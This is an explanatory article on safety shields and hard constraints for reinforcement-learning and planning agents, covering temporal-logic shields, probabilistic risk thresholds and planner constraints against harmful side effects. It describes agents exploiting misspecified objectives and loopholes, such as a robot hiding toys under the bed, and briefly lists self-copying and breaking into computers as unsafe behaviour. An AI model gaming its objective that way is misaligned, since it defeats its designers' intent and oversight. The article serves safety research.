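# Hard constraints and safety shields around explicitly specified agents

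## Explicitly specified agents and the problem of a wrong objective

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. In *If We Succeed*, Stuart Russell (2022) applies the word to humans, robots, corporations and even thermostats. An explicitly specified agent is an artificial agent whose model of the world, objective and decision procedure are all written in a form with a defined meaning, so that an engineer can work out from them how the agent will behave. The engineer can also check each action against a formal rule before the agent takes it, and block any action that breaks the rule. The rule is a hard constraint if no amount of reward can justify breaking it, and a shield is the program that enforces it while the agent runs. Designers add these rules because the objective, which states what the agent is for, is very hard to write correctly.

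### A robot in a child's bedroom

A household robot has ten minutes to tidy a bedroom with three toys on the floor. The *state* describes everything that affects what happens next: where the robot is, where each toy is, and how many minutes remain. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, such as carrying a toy to the shelf, pushing a toy under the bed, or waiting. A *reward* is a number the designers assign to each step. Here the robot earns one point per minute for every toy that is no longer on open floor. A *policy* assigns each state either an action or a probability for each available action.

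Together these make up a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trial and error. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the process as

$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{P}, H, r, \gamma, \rho \rangle$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions, $\mathcal{P}(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $H$ is the length of a run, $r(s,a)$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and $\rho$ gives the probabilities of the starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. If the gripper drops a toy one time in ten, that fact is an entry in $\mathcal{P}$.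 The value of a policy $\pi$ is the reward it collects on average over a run,

$$V_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H} \gamma^h\, r(s_h,a_h)\right],$$

and an optimal policy is one with the highest value. Nothing else that the designers had in mind enters the calculation.

### What it means for the parts to have a meaning

In an agent with "explicit semantics", each component represents something definite about the world or the task, and the ways of combining components also have definite meanings. An engineer who doubts the entry for the gripper can therefore watch it lift a hundred toys and correct the number. Nobody can do this with a single weight in a large neural network, because no one knows what that weight stands for.

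Russell calls systems built like this throughout "well-founded AI". His written testimony for a US Senate hearing on 25 July 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023), describes it as AI that builds on "a rigorous, decomposable semantic substrate", such as a system of logical or probabilistic knowledge, and lets people derive the properties of the whole agent from well-defined components and how they fit together. His slides from the same year, *Safe AI*, add that such a system rests on verified software, meaning programs proved to match their specification. The Senate testimony lists formal verification as a separate line of research, so he does not always draw the boundary in the same place. AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an interview for the fellowship programme that funds this work, describes a well-founded system as one where people can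 rigorously understand how it works, what it knows, what it wants and what it will do.

Because the robot is decomposable, the engineer can change its model of the bedroom separately from its reward. If the parents lay a slippery floor, the engineer changes the transition probabilities, leaves the reward alone and computes a new policy. If the planner is proven always to return an optimal policy, the engineer also knows something about how the robot will behave in rooms where nobody has tried it, provided that the model of those rooms is right.

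An explicit specification can be learned as well as written by hand. In *If We Succeed*, Russell compares it to science, which consists of well-defined statements that people learned from data. Researchers in this tradition now combine several sources. ProbComp (2026), a project on probabilistic programming (writing probability models as computer code), reports that engineers write part of its systems' source code, while other parts come from data or from descriptions in natural language. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model while building a symbolic abstraction of it that verification tools can operate on. The paper sets out a research programme, and its evidence is more about the components, such as learned models with a measurable abstraction error, than about any finished agent.

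Many real systems combine explicit and learned parts. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, searches an explicit tree of future moves, but neural networks guide which branches it explores and evaluate the resulting positions. A reader can follow the search without knowing why one position scored better than another.

### A correct planner with a wrong objective

Suppose that in the bedroom pushing a toy under the bed takes one minute, carrying it to the shelf takes three, every action succeeds, and there is no discounting. A robot that uses the shelf clears its toys at the end of minutes three, six and nine, and collects 15 points in ten minutes. A robot that pushes the toys under the bed clears them at the end of minutes one, two and three, and collects 27. No policy can beat 27, because no action clears more than one toy a minute, so leaving all three toys under the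 bed is provably optimal.

Russell (2024), in *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, remembers tidying his own room this way as a child. The parents in the example wanted toys on a shelf where someone could find them, and the designers wrote down a count of toys on open floor. Misspecification is the name for such a gap between what people wrote and what they intended. Readable parts make the gap easier to find. Anyone who looks at the reward with a suspicious mind can see the problem before switching the robot on, whereas with large language models, as Russell told the Senate, people do not even know what the objectives are. But readable parts do nothing to close the gap. The proof relates the robot's behaviour to the written reward, and the parents' wishes appear nowhere in it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) grants formal verification a 100% guarantee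 "given specified assumptions", and a proof about a specification cannot establish that it was the right one to write. (The same document judged that the methods of 2025 could not yet support strong assurances about how frontier systems behave.)

When the objective is wrong, a better planner can produce a worse outcome. A weak planner that never considers the space under the bed will put the toys on the shelf, and the parents will think the objective was fine. In his slides, Russell summarises the problem as "better AI => worse outcomes" when people have defined the objective incompletely or incorrectly, and credits the point to a 2020 paper by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. His usual example is the social media feed. An algorithm that maximises clicks can do so by learning what people like, or by changing people until their clicks are easier to predict, a method that nobody specified or ruled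 out.

A better reward, with a point deducted for every toy under the bed and for each other fault the designers can list, may well be enough for a bedroom. Russell accepts that fixed objectives did well in the laboratory. In October 2026 remarks reported in InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, he explains that people can foresee most of what a command will lead to if a robot can only drive around a laboratory and greet visitors. This becomes harder when the system has many more options and acts where mistakes have serious consequences. He calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched should turn to gold and got exactly that, food and family included. In medicine, the designers do not even have a single wish to write down, because patients, families, doctors and insurers want different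 things and a system cannot know in advance what each of them prefers. Russell proposes building machines that remain uncertain about the objective and learn about it from human behaviour. Hard constraints, by contrast, leave the fixed objective in place.

### Penalties, caps and blocks

The case for constraints starts from the idea that people find it easier to name a few disasters than to state everything they want. Russell argues similarly in the 2024 talk that "safe" is too general to define, since it depends on context and culture, but that people can define some plainly unsafe behaviour fairly clearly, such as an AI system copying itself without permission or breaking into other computers. A year earlier, he had told the Senate that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that pose an existential risk. These positions are consistent because a short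 list of clear prohibitions is easier to write than a definition of safety but covers less.

Engineers use "constraint" for several different methods, though, and the guarantees differ greatly. The survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* sorts the methods by whether designers shape the reward, add a second cost function, or block unsafe actions at run time. To see the difference, suppose the bedroom opens onto a staircase, and cutting across the top step saves the robot time worth six points.

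If the reward includes a penalty for crossing the step, the optimal policy still crosses whenever the shortcut gains more points than the penalty subtracts. With a penalty of five, the robot crosses and comes out one point ahead. If the designers raise the penalty to ten, the robot stays off the stairs until a day when there are more toys and the shortcut gains twelve. The penalty is part of the objective, so the designers have to set its size correctly relative to everything else in the objective, which is the problem they started with. A robot that learns by trial and error also has to try the step before it can learn about the penalty.

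A cap on expected cost keeps the accounts apart. The designers define a separate cost $c(s,a)$, here one unit for each move onto the top step, and ask for the policy with the highest reward among those whose average total cost $V_c(\pi)$ stays within a threshold $\xi$:

$$\max_\pi V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le \xi.$$

Wachi and colleagues count this among the most popular formulations, and one reason is that it is closely related to subtracting a penalty from the reward. If reward and cost share a discount factor, then $V_{r-\lambda c}(\pi) = V_r(\pi) - \lambda V_c(\pi)$, so an algorithm can use $\lambda$ as the penalty weight and adjust it until the average cost is within the threshold. Designers no longer have to guess the weight, but the guarantee covers only the average cost.

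A toy problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how weak that promise can be. One action earns a unit of reward, does a unit of damage and can be repeated, and the other action ends the run. If damage must not exceed five in any run, the best policy takes the harmful action exactly five times and then stops. If only the expected damage must not exceed five, the paper's optimal policy takes the harmful action with probability 5/6 at each turn. Damage still averages five, but one run in six does none at all, about a third of runs go over five, and about 13% go over ten. This may be acceptable to a company with ten thousand robots and a budget for scratched furniture, but it should not be acceptable to a family with one robot in a house with stairs.

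Capping the expected number of unsafe steps per run at a very small $\delta$ also keeps the probability of ever entering an unsafe state at or below $\delta$, because any run that enters one contains at least one unsafe step. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this to turn a limit on the probability of harm into a cap on cumulative cost. The converse does not hold. A policy that enters an unsafe state in one run out of a hundred, and then stays there for fifty steps, has a 1% probability of harm and an expected count of 0.5, so a cap of 0.01 would rule it out even though it meets a 1% limit on the probability.

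When the robot stands beside the staircase, a block either removes "drive onto the top step" from its options or has the shield replace that action with another. The policy then maximises reward over the remaining actions, however many points the shortcut is worth. In the notation of Wachi and colleagues, the cost of each step must stay within its threshold with probability one. They also show that a budget for a whole run can take this form. The system keeps a running balance of the damage still allowed, and permits an action only if its cost fits within that balance. A limit of five units in any run can therefore be a hard constraint, but a limit of five units on average cannot. Hard constraints usually reduce the reward the agent can earn, since it has fewer policies to choose from.

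*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) applied the block to learning agents by enforcing properties written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time. Engineers compute a shield from a safety specification, a formal statement of what must never happen, and an environment model, which describes how the world can respond. The specification does not depend on the objective, which is the main attraction when an agent's reward is doubtful. The designers can get the reward badly wrong and the robot will still keep off the stairs, as long as the specification and the model are right.

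### People write the constraints too

Blocking the stairs doesn't stop the agent from putting the toys under the bed. Someone has to write another rule to prevent that, and the highest-scoring plan may then be to put the toys behind the curtain. Russell's "loophole principle" concerns this tendency of optimisers. Like the objective, each rule is a person's attempt to write down what they meant. If people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly, it is unclear why they would do better with prohibitions. Hard constraints either escape the problem of the wrong objective or move it into the rules.

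The answer may differ between parts of the system, because human judgement enters at several points. Someone decides which events the rule forbids and defines the predicates, the yes-or-no statements that the rule refers to, which determine which sensor readings count as "on the stairs". The environment model reflects a person's view of what can happen, including whether a rug can slide under a wheel. Designers also choose the fallback, what the robot does when no action counts as safe or when the model is wrong. The robot still uses the objective, with whatever errors it had before, to choose among the actions that the rules allow.

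## How a shield is computed from a written rule and a model

The rule against the top step is easy to enforce, because a robot beside the stairs can always stay where it is. Many other dangers have to be avoided earlier. A car has to brake well before it reaches a cliff, and a program that checked only the car's next position would not intervene until it was too late to stop. A shield therefore requires the set of states from which the agent can still avoid the danger. Engineers compute this set in advance from the safety specification and the environment model. Alshiekh and colleagues show how, using a hot-water tank example small enough to check by hand.

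### The tank and its rule

The tank holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second. An open inlet valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and a closed one lets in nothing. Once a second, a learning agent chooses whether the valve is open or closed. The agent tries to save energy used by a heater that keeps the water warm. The heater's consumption depends on the water level in a way the agent has to discover. Whatever the agent learns, the tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

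Alshiekh and colleagues write these requirements in linear temporal logic:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\mathbf{G}(\text{level} > 0)\\
\wedge\;&\mathbf{G}(\text{level} < 100)\\
\wedge\;&\mathbf{G}\big((\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{XX}\,\text{close} \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{close})\big)\\
\wedge\;&\mathbf{G}\big((\text{close} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{open}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{XX}\,\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{XXX}\,\text{open})\big)
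\end{aligned}
$$

The predicates are "level > 0", "level < 100", "open" and "close". The sign $\wedge$ means "and", and the arrow means "if ... then". $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next second", so $\mathbf{XX}$ means "two seconds from now". $\mathbf{G}$ means "now and at every later second". The first two lines require the level to stay strictly between 0 and 100. The third requires that if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it stays closed for the two seconds after that, which makes three closed seconds in a row. The last line likewise requires the valve to stay open for three seconds in a row when it opens.

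The logic has two more operators that the tank does not need, $\mathbf{F}$ for "eventually" and $\mathbf{U}$ for "until". *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) defines $\mathbf{F}$ and $\mathbf{G}$ using $\mathbf{U}$. "Eventually $p$" means "true until $p$", and "always $p$" means "not eventually not $p$".

Shields enforce only some of the formulas the logic can express, called safety properties. A formula is a safety property if every violation has a *bad prefix*, a finite sequence of events after which the formula can no longer be satisfied. If a tank must never overflow, any sequence of events that ends in an overflow is a bad prefix. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" has no bad prefix, because a drone that has wandered for a week may still arrive. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property, as in the example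 in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* of a drone that must arrive within 30 minutes. Without a deadline, a shield can at most stop the drone from doing something that makes arrival impossible, such as draining its battery on the way.

### From the formula to a game

A shield needs both the water level and the time since the valve last moved to determine what the rule permits. Standard algorithms translate any safety formula in this logic into an *automaton*, a machine with finitely many states that reads events one at a time and stores only the information needed to check the rule. The tank's automaton has six ordinary states and an error state. In two of the ordinary states, the valve has kept its setting for at least three seconds and may move. In the other four, it has been open or closed for one or two seconds and must stay as it is.

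The environment model is a second automaton, with one state for each whole litre from 0 to 99. Each second, the level stays the same or rises by one or two litres if the valve is open, and stays the same or falls by one litre if it is closed. The model contains no probabilities and leaves out the heater, since the rule does not depend on energy use. It must allow everything the real tank can do, but it may allow more. The proofs below rely on this over-approximation.

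The algorithm then combines the two automata into a game. Each pair of a water level and a valve state becomes one state of the game, which gives 6 × 100 = 600 states. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all violations of the rule into one error state and all departures from the model into another, for a total of 602. One player controls the valve, and the other chooses any change of water level that the model allows. The second player is treated as hostile because a valve strategy that wins against a hostile opponent also works when the water level changes for ordinary physical reasons.

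### Working backwards from the error

To find the winning region, the algorithm marks the error state as lost and works backwards from it. In each round, it also marks as lost every state from which the water player can move the game into a lost state whatever the valve player does. The algorithm stops when a round marks no new states, and the unmarked states are the winning region. Its running time is proportional to the size of the game.

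For the tank, the calculation takes three rounds. Suppose the valve has been closed for two seconds and the level is 1. The valve has to stay closed for another second, the level may fall to 0, and so the state is lost. A valve that has been open for two seconds with 98 litres in the tank is lost too, because the next second may bring the level to 100. The first round marks six states of this kind. The second marks three more, which can lead into the first six, and the third finds nothing. Leaving aside level 0, where the tank is already dry, the lost states are these:

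| Valve | What the rule permits next | Lost levels (litres) |
|---|---|---|
| Closed for 1 second | stay closed | 1–2 |
| Closed for 2 seconds | stay closed | 1 |
| Closed for 3 seconds or more | open or stay closed | none |
| Open for 1 second | stay open | 96–99 |
| Open for 2 seconds | stay open | 98–99 |
| Open for 3 seconds or more | close or stay open | none |

The shield permits an action only if every result that the model allows lies in the winning region. If the valve opens at 93 litres, it has to stay open for three seconds, which can add at most 3 × 2 = 6 litres while nothing flows out. The level reaches 99 at worst, and the valve can then close. If it opens at 94, the level may reach 100, so the shield forbids opening above 93. If the valve closes, it has to stay closed for three seconds, and up to three litres can flow out while nothing flows in, so the shield forbids closing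 below 4. The limits are looser when the valve is already free to move: it may stay open up to 97 litres and stay closed down to 2.

The engineers wrote down the tank's limits, its flow rates and a fact about the valve, and the algorithm computed the thresholds 93 and 4, which appear nowhere in the formula. This is an advantage over writing a rule such as "do not open above 95" from intuition. But the algorithm follows the specification even when it is wrong, just as a planner optimizes a wrong reward. If someone leaves out the term $\mathbf{XXX}\,\text{open}$ at the end of the last line, the valve only has to stay open for two seconds. The algorithm then permits opening up to 95 litres, every proof still holds, and the valve wears out early.

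### Before or after the agent's choice

Engineers can place the shield before or after the agent's decision. A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. At 96 litres, with the valve long closed, a pre-shield offers only "close". If the agent picks "open" in the same state, a post-shield changes it to "close".

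A pre-shield leaves the final decision with the agent, but the learning algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden actions. Some common algorithms have versions that can. A post-shield works with any agent, including one that has finished learning and cannot change, but learning can go wrong when the agent proposes one action and sees the result of another. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two remedies. The training program can punish the agent for the action it proposed, or credit that action with the reward that the replacement earned. With the second remedy, an unsafe action may become part of the agent's best policy, because the agent never experiences its consequences. Punishment does not guarantee that the agent gives up the unsafe action either, so the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

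The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one. In one of the paper's experiments, a robot crosses a 15 × 9 grid while another robot circles the centre. Only the version with three ranked actions and no punishment found the best path, while the versions with a single proposed action or with punishments found worse ones. In a smaller grid with bombs, an unshielded robot with a large penalty for unsafe actions never earned as much reward as the shielded robot.

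### What the proofs establish

Alshiekh and colleagues first prove *correctness*, meaning that the shielded system never breaks the specification and always has at least one permitted action, whatever the agent learns or tries. By construction, every state in the winning region has an action that keeps the system inside the region, whatever the environment does, so a system that starts inside and takes only such actions never leaves. The proof requires no facts about the agent, so it holds even if the agent is a neural network that nobody understands.

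The shield also has *minimal interference*: it forbids an action only if it has to. The paper proves this by constructing, for any action the shield blocks, another environment that fits the model and everything observed so far, and in which the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. The shield cannot tell this environment from the real one, so it has to block the action. What counts as minimal therefore depends on how precise the model is. If at least half a litre always flows out of the real tank each second, three seconds with the valve open add at most 4.5 litres, so opening it at 95 would be harmless, but a shield whose model allows zero outflow still forbids it.

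Finally, the shield *preserves convergence*. The environment and the shield together form another Markov decision process, so a learning algorithm guaranteed to find an optimal policy in any such process will also find one here. This holds only if the agent can see both the environment's state and the shield's, and the rule for replacing actions stays fixed. The resulting policy is the best of those the shield permits, as measured by the specified reward.

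All three results are relative to the model. If the water level changes in a way the model excludes, the valve player wins the game. For example, if someone empties a bucket into the tank and the level jumps from 50 to 60 litres in a second, the game enters the extra state for departures from the model, which the paper calls a "paradise state". Departures can't count as losses, because the water player could then win from anywhere by making a half-full tank overflow at once, and no shield would exist. The correctness theorem therefore states that the system keeps to the rule unless the environment has already done something the model excludes.

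After such a departure, the guarantee no longer holds. Every action in the paradise state leads back to a winning state, so a shield built exactly to this definition then permits every action, including opening the valve at 99 litres. Practical systems therefore need a fallback, such as braking or landing. A program can detect the departure and raise an alarm, because an impossible reading shows that the model is wrong. A wrong reward produces no such signal, because a robot that pushes toys under the bed still collects its points as planned.

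The tool presented in *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) leaves this choice to the user. It handles systems with continuous quantities such as speed and height. The user sets bounds on these quantities and decides whether leaving the bounds counts as safe, unsafe or an error, or has the tool determine this by sampling points outside them. In the paper's example, a player must keep a ball bouncing, and the rule is that the ball must not come to rest. Under this same rule, the shield forbids hitting the ball when it is moving too fast if leaving the bounds counts as unsafe, but permits more if leaving counts as safe.

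### Shields that accept some risk

The worst-case view treats likely and barely possible events alike. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a drone flying near buildings in a south-west wind. If the wind may push the drone off course at every step, even cells three steps from a building can be unsafe, because three gusts in a row would cause a crash. In a narrower street there might be no safe cells, so there would be no shield to compute.

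Probabilistic shields use the transition probabilities and accept a limited risk. The engineers choose a threshold $\varepsilon$ and a horizon of $h$ steps. The risk of action $a$ in state $s$ is the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps if the agent takes $a$ now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards:

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathcal{P}(s' \mid s,a)\; \min_{\pi} \Pr\nolimits_{\pi}\big(\text{unsafe within } h-1 \text{ steps from } s'\big).$$

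The shield permits the actions whose risk is at most $\varepsilon$. The calculation again runs backwards, from zero steps remaining to one, two and so on, and its time grows in proportion to the numbers of states and actions and to the horizon. Engineers often use a finite horizon because even a rare accident becomes almost certain over unlimited time, which would make an infinite-horizon shield nearly as strict as a worst-case one. The length of the mission or the life of the battery is a natural choice of horizon.

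A shield with a short horizon can miss dangers that take longer to develop. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) tested an early version that looked ten steps ahead in the arcade game Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player through a maze. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. In the largest, with four ghosts, it raised the average score from about −129 to 340, but the player won no games with or without it. Looking only ten steps ahead, the shield could not detect in time that the ghosts were closing in from all sides.

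### The drone experiments

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports two drone experiments, one with a worst-case shield and one with probabilistic shields. In both, a drone learns to deliver a package across a grid, and a pre-shield gives it the list of permitted moves. The reward includes a penalty for collisions whether or not there is a shield, so the experiments compare a penalty alone with a penalty plus a shield.

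In the first experiment, a second drone shares the airspace and is modeled as trying to cause a collision. The shielded drone never collided, even in training. Because the shield handled the hardest part of the task, the drone learned to deliver efficiently in a fraction of the time the unshielded drone needed. The unshielded drone eventually earned a similar reward and learned to avoid collisions, but it learned this by colliding.

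In the second experiment, each cell has its own wind direction, and the wind displaces the drone with a probability of 5%. The researchers trained the drone without a shield, and with shields that looked 20 steps ahead and used risk thresholds of 0.00, 0.03 and 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest and narrowest path between the buildings, with a relatively high risk of hitting one. With thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05, it also flew between them, but slightly further from the walls. With the threshold at 0.00, which banned risk completely, it flew all the way around them. The drone learned faster and earned a higher reward with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 than with 0.00 or no shield.

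These grids are small and simulated, and their shields had an exact model of the wind, so they show what shielding can do in favourable conditions. They also show that the choice of threshold affects performance. The agent cannot take more risk than the threshold permits, however large the reward, but within that limit it will take risks whenever they increase its reward. The designers must still decide how much safety to give up for a faster delivery, as they did when they set the size of a penalty, although a probability of crashing is easier to discuss than a number of points.

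### How permitted risks add up

The shield applies the 0.03 threshold to one decision at a time and assumes that the agent will be as careful as possible afterwards. The agent may take another risk at the next step, so the drone may crash on more than 3% of its flights. A worst-case shield doesn't have this problem, because the risk it allows at each step is zero and so the total is also zero.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the problem with a run of four steps. At each step the agent can take a harmless action or one that leads to disaster with probability 0.1, and the total risk should not exceed 0.1. The agent can take the dangerous action once and stay within this limit. But each time it tries to take that action, the risk from then on is exactly 0.1 if it takes only harmless actions afterwards, so the shield always allows it. An agent that takes the dangerous action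 at all four steps has a 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, chance of disaster. The article accepts this flaw because the alternatives are harder to compute or block too much. Jansen and colleagues had already acknowledged that a sequence of bad choices could defeat their shield.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that in some environments no shield can both enforce a limit strictly between 0 and 1 on the probability of harm and leave alone every policy that meets the limit. Suppose a fair coin sends an agent into one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and a fatal one, and the limit on the probability of death is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but under a policy that takes it in both, the agent always dies. When the agent proposes the fatal action in the left room, the shield has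 no information about what the agent would have done in the right room. Blocking the action in either room interferes with a policy that meets the limit, and permitting it in both fails to enforce the limit. When the limit is zero, worst-case shields can enforce it without interfering with any acceptable policy.

The same paper constructs shields that keep the guarantee but allow the agent less freedom. They first permit only the safest actions, then add other choices one at a time, for instance from logs of the agent's behaviour, checking each time that the total risk is still within the limit. The benefit varies widely between models. In a drone-delivery model with a limit of 20%, a worst-case shield permitted 21% of a reckless agent's choices. The new shield permitted 66% and kept the probability of a crash at 20%. A step-by-step shield permitted every choice, and the probability of a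 crash was 24%. In a power-management model with a limit of 1%, the step-by-step shield also blocked nothing and left the probability of failure at 48%. The new shield reduced it to 1%, but permitted only slightly more choices than the worst-case shield, 79% against 77%.

Another way to make the guarantee hold is to give the agent a risk budget. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds information to the state so that the limit applies to the policy as a whole. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, divide the total allowed risk among the steps. This is simple but can be strict. Dividing 0.1 equally over the four steps allows 0.025 at each, so the agent could never take the dangerous action, although taking it once would be acceptable.

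Hamel-De le Court and colleagues have the agent distribute the budget. With each action, the agent declares how much risk it reserves for each possible next state, and the shield checks that the average does not exceed the remaining budget. In the two-room example, the agent would have to decide before the coin lands which room gets the budget. The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions, their shield permits exactly the policies that meet the limit. This is consistent with the impossibility result because the agent's declaration commits it to a risk level for the room it does not enter, and the shield previously lacked that information. The proof also covers models that give a range for each probability, using the worst value in the range.

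### Software and scale

Until recently, using a shield meant learning a modelling language and writing code to connect the shield to the learning program. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a library for Python, which most researchers use for their learning experiments. The user supplies a model, a property such as "reach an unsafe state within 15 steps", and a threshold such as 0.05. The library computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and then filters the agent's choices. The user also writes a short function that maps the agent's observations to model states, unless the environment comes from a companion collection of grid worlds, which generates its own models.

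In one of these grid worlds, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava. With shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, it earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but kept falling in throughout training.

The main limit on computing a shield is the number of states. The tank needed 602, and its shield took less than a second to compute, but the number of states multiplies when systems interact. Ten such tanks on a shared water supply would have about 600¹⁰ combinations, or roughly 6 × 10²⁷. TempestPy lists every state individually, which Pranger and Könighofer say restricts it to small state spaces. The largest model that Heck and colleagues tested had about 87,000 states. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the best methods can handle environments with billions of states, but real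 applications may have far more.

Engineers reach the larger figures by leaving details out of the model. A full model of one Pac-Man maze had roughly 10⁵⁰ states, and Jansen and colleagues reduced it to about 10¹² by ignoring which dots the player had already eaten, because eaten dots pose no danger. They then processed the remaining states in pieces of about a million, which took around six hours for the largest maze. Omitting a detail is harmless only if the detail has no effect on safety, which a person has to judge. Brorholt and colleagues warn that a badly chosen omission can make a shield unsound.

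Continuous systems are harder to model because they have infinitely many states. A ball, for example, has infinitely many possible speeds and heights. Uppaal Coshy therefore divides the range of each quantity into intervals and treats each combination of intervals as one state. It simulates each action from sample points to estimate where the action can lead, because the exact answer cannot be computed in general. The samples can miss rare outcomes, so the model may omit behaviour that the real system can show, the reverse of an over-approximation. Brorholt and colleagues suggest testing the finished shield statistically, which provides evidence of safety but not proof.

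Worst-case shields remain the best understood, but Goodall and Belardinelli consider them reasonable only for known environments or simple specifications. Much of the work published in 2026 tries to relax the requirement of a known environment by learning the model from data.

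## What an agent's explicit semantics adds to a constraint

A shield's guarantee holds even for an agent that nobody understands, so anything that explicit semantics adds to a constraint must be separate from that guarantee. An explicit planner can account for a constraint while planning, before any action has to be blocked. Engineers can also prove why a readable agent acts as it does, whereas they can check only the actions of an opaque agent.

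### Constraints inside a planner

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, asked how to stop a machine from doing harm while it carries out an order. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not injure a human being. In one of their examples, someone tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and it meets that goal by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody has copied to tape.

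Their agent is a classical planner. It starts with a list of statements about the world, a goal, and, for each action, what the action requires and which statements it makes true or false. The planner picks actions that achieve the goal, then actions that meet the requirements of those actions, and so on until the plan is complete. Because every effect is written down, the planner can check it against a constraint before any action is taken.

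The constraint $\text{dont-disturb}(C)$ tells the agent never to make the condition $C$ false. To protect the files, $C$ can be "$f$ is on tape, or $f$ still exists", for every file $f$. Let $W_0$ describe the world at the start and $W_j$ the world after the $j$-th of $n$ actions, and let $\theta$ stand for any choice of particular objects, such as the file paper.tex, to put in place of the variables. A plan satisfies the constraint if, for every $\theta$ and every $j$ from 1 to $n$,

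$$W_0 \models C\theta \;\text{ implies }\; W_j \models C\theta,$$

where $\models$ means that the description on the left makes the condition on the right true. The agent must not create new violations, but it may leave old ones alone. If the condition is that nobody else can read a user's files, and one of them is already readable when the agent starts, the agent need not fix it. As a result, no set of these constraints can contradict itself, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

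Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it works out when each effect of the action would break each constraint. For example, deleting paper.tex means the file no longer exists, which breaks the constraint if paper.tex is not on tape. The planner can respond in four ways. It can *disavow* the problem if the effect was already true at the start, since the action changes nothing. If the harmful effect occurs only in certain circumstances, the planner can *confront* it by adding steps that prevent those circumstances. It can *evade* the problem by ensuring that the constraint still holds after the action. Otherwise it must *refuse* the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

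With paper.tex, the planner can't disavow, because the file exists, and it can't confront, because deletion always removes a file. It can evade by copying the file to tape first, or refuse the deletion and free the space some other way. If deleting unsaved files is the only way to free enough space, the agent declines the order. A pre-shield would leave "delete paper.tex" off the list of permitted actions, and the agent would have to discover that a tape copy makes the deletion permissible. The planner gets that missing condition from the test and can adopt it as another goal. Each test is quick, with time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. The whole search may be faster, because there are fewer plans to consider, or much slower, because the safe plans are longer.

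A weaker constraint, *restore*, has to hold only when the plan ends, and the planner drops it if it conflicts with the user's order. An agent that unpacks old mail files to search them should pack them again afterwards, unless the user asked for them unpacked. *Restore* is therefore a preference, whereas *dont-disturb* is a hard constraint. The planner first finds a safe plan and then adds cleanup steps, dropping any that prove impossible. It may miss a tidier plan because it does not reconsider the actions that made the mess.

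People have to supply the conditions. Weld and Etzioni note that users may have different notions of harm, and that an agent whose safety depends on carefully engineered reflexes would have to be rebuilt for each notion. With dont-disturb, a user can state a new condition without changing the planner. Weld and Etzioni offer no list of harms, and they end by asking whether such constraints are the right way to represent harm.

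The method also assumes that the agent knows the starting state completely and correctly, that nothing else changes the world, and that each action's description lists everything the action changes. If the description of a "move" command omits that it overwrites any file with the same name, the planner will accept plans that destroy files. This error is similar to leaving a term out of an objective, because in both cases the planner doesn't account for something missing from its specification.

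### Programs whose reasons engineers can check

Another kind of readable agent is a belief-desire-intention program. Its beliefs are stored statements such as "the brakes have failed", its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is now pursuing. A programmer usually writes its plans, specifying for each the event that triggers it and the beliefs that must hold first. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends such programs because a model checker, a tool that explores every possible execution, can examine the same code the agent will run. The checking is done beforehand, so it does not slow the agent down.

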